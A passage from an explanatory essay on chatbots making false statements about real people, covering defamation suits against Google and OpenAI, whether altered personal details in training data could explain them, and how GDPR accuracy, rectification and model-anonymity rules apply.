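An admission is evidence only to the extent that the system would make it more often if it were true than if it were false. If, under persistent questioning, the chatbot would admit to a designed bias 60 percent of the time whether or not Google had built one, the admission would provide no evidence either way.

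Other statements in the same complaint give more reason for doubt. Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, wrote that Google had apologized to Starbuck, which he alleges is false. Gemma retracted its sexual abuse allegations and then wrote that the same fictional women had accused him of workplace mistreatment. A Google system also gave the number of users who had received false information about him as exactly 2,843,917. A model could obtain such a figure only if Google had connected it to a count of those users. Adams accepted that this was possible, but nothing yet suggests that Google did so.

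In Walters's case, by contrast, when Riehl challenged ChatGPT about the invented lawsuit, it still answered that the document appeared to be a genuine complaint against Walters. A chatbot's answers about whether it invented a claim are not reliable evidence of where the claim came from.

Starbuck's complaint contains one better kind of evidence, a comparison. Bard allegedly supplied arguments for executing him but refused to argue that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing member of Congress, should be put to death. Repeating this test with many people and identical wording could reveal unequal treatment, but even that would not show that Google intended the difference.

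### Why the outputs can't rule out replacement

The cases provide no evidence that fake details in training data caused the false statements, but they can't rule it out either, because a model can produce the same sentence whether it invented a birth date or memorized a fake one.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly would help somewhat, because it can show whether one false answer is much more likely than the others. If a model gives the same false date 90 percent of the time, the chance of getting that date ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If its most likely answer has a probability of only 5 percent, that chance is about one in 10 trillion. But a misleading association can make one false answer much more likely without any replacement, while random surrogates and ordinary guessing both produce varied answers.

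Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues (2023) report in *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models* that GPT-4 gave different wrong information about a dead chemistry professor, including his date of death, in two conversations with identical prompts. This variation doesn't show whether GPT-4's training data contained false dates.

Only the training records could settle the matter, and the companies keep most of them secret, but Canadian privacy regulators have obtained some information about OpenAI. The company masks personal details, as described earlier, in both public web data and licensed datasets, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI's ChatGPT*. The full report, *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), adds that OpenAI applied its recent measures only to models after GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

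The made-up lawsuit against Walters came from GPT-3.5, so this masking can't have caused that error. But OpenAI, or whoever supplied the text, could have replaced personal details earlier. For example, a licensed collection of court judgments or medical records might already have contained fake details when OpenAI received it.

Less is known about Google, whose published description of Gemma mentions automated filtering of some personal information but doesn't explain what, if anything, replaces it. Discovery in Starbuck's case could reveal more if his lawyers ask about the treatment of personal details as well as about political bias.

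### Is a fake birth date inaccurate personal data?

European data-protection law treats false statements differently from defamation law. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Article 5(1)(d) requires the organization responsible for the data to keep it accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccuracies without delay. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected (rectification), and Article 17 gives them a right to erasure in some circumstances. Zhang and colleagues explain that a company usually has one month to deal with an erasure request, or up to three months for a complex one.

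Suppose a developer leaves Tamsin Orrelby's name in its training text but changes her birth date from 3 May 1968 to 19 November 1974. The argument that this breaks the accuracy rule is simple:

1. Orrelby is identifiable from her name and the other details.
2. The new date is information about her, even though it is false.
3. The developer's own tool made it false.
4. By storing the text and training a model on it, the developer processes the false information.

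Calling it pseudonymization to replace personal details with fake ones would not help the developer, because the GDPR's narrow definition does not cover text that keeps the person's real name in the same sentence as the fake details.

The developer's best reply is that, under Article 5(1)(d), accuracy depends on the purpose of the processing. If the only purpose is to teach a model how sentences about birth dates work, 1974 works as well as 1968. This argument might succeed for a model that only detects personal details in documents, but it is much weaker for a chatbot that answers questions about people, because users will take the date as a fact about Orrelby. No regulator or court appears to have decided whether the argument holds for training text with replaced details.

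Correcting the date would also defeat the purpose of replacing it, since the developer would have to restore her true birth date. Masking or deleting the false date would remove the inaccuracy without restoring the true one.

Replacing Orrelby's name as well makes her claim much weaker, as long as nothing else in the text identifies her. A real person named Clara Benwick might then complain that the text gives false information about her. The developer could reply that it meant no real person, but this would be less convincing once a chatbot repeated the information in response to a question about her.

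### Blocking an answer or correcting it

In April 2024, noyb filed a complaint about this kind of detail, a wrong birth date that ChatGPT had given for a public figure. IAPP's *Ghosts in the algorithm* presumes the figure is Max Schrems, noyb's founder. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI responded that it couldn't correct the date and could only block it in answers to certain prompts. noyb argues that blocking isn't enough, because the GDPR applies to information inside the system as well as to what users see.

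Nothing public indicates that the wrong date came from a surrogate. An ordinary guess would explain it, as it would explain the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai.

The cause of a false statement would affect how OpenAI could correct it. If the false detail came from a surrogate, it would be in the training text, and the company could find and remove it before training the next model. If the model had guessed, there might be no false entry to remove, and the company would have to block the answer, train the model to abstain, or give it a reliable source to consult.

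OpenAI has adopted some of these remedies. The Canadian regulators report that it now uses web search to handle correction requests, so that ChatGPT can answer from current public information. OpenAI can also block particular details about public figures. Web search is of little use to someone like Holmen, about whom there may be no reliable public information. It can also introduce errors, as the cases against Google suggest.

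The Canadian investigation ended in May 2026 with the regulators divided. The federal regulator considered the complaint conditionally resolved because of OpenAI's new measures, while the regulators in British Columbia and Alberta considered it unresolved because OpenAI's models still relied on data scraped without valid consent. The regulators also criticized OpenAI for giving users too little warning about inaccuracies. Until recently, OpenAI had not tested the accuracy of what ChatGPT told users about people. These findings apply Canadian law, so they do not settle what the GDPR requires.

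### Does the model itself contain personal data?

The reach of the rights to correction and erasure depends partly on whether a trained model contains personal data. In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data-protection authority argued that it does not, because a model stores numerical relationships between fragments of words rather than records about identifiable people. On this view, storing a model does not by itself count as processing personal data. The GDPR still covers the training text, users' questions and the model's answers, so Orrelby could object to a false answer but could not demand a correction to the model itself.

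The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a more cautious position in December 2024. In Opinion 28/2024, it said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. For the model to count as anonymous, its developer must show that the likelihood of someone extracting that data, or obtaining it by querying the model, is insignificant, taking into account all means reasonably likely to be used. Authorities must assess this for each model.

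In memorization experiments by Lukas and colleagues, attacks recovered some personal details from the models but not others. This supports the Board's approach and is a good reason to test each model instead of assuming it retains every detail or none.

Neither position directly addresses fake details planted in training data. If a model memorizes the false date beside Orrelby's name, someone could extract false personal data that was in the training text. If the model guesses the same date, the text held no such data to extract. Under the Board's test, only the model that memorized the date would clearly contain this piece of data, although both would give Orrelby the same wrong answer.

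In May 2024, the Board's task force on ChatGPT addressed the answers themselves, concluding that warning users about possible errors is useful but does not satisfy the accuracy principle. In Walters's case, by contrast, warnings helped OpenAI win under American defamation law. *Notat vedrørende AI-modellers anonymitet*, a legal memo for Statens It, the Danish state's IT agency, cites the task force as evidence that cases over GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were still pending.

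The law may change before regulators resolve these disputes. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for an organization with no reasonable means of identifying the person. That could help developers whose text contains only surrogates, but it would make little difference when a false birth date appears beside a real full name.

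In Holmen's complaint, noyb asks the authority to order OpenAI to remove one answer and to fine-tune its model so that it produces accurate results about him. It also suggests a fine. To comply with the fine-tuning order, OpenAI could train the model on the truth about a private family, which would create a new privacy problem, or train it to decline questions about him.
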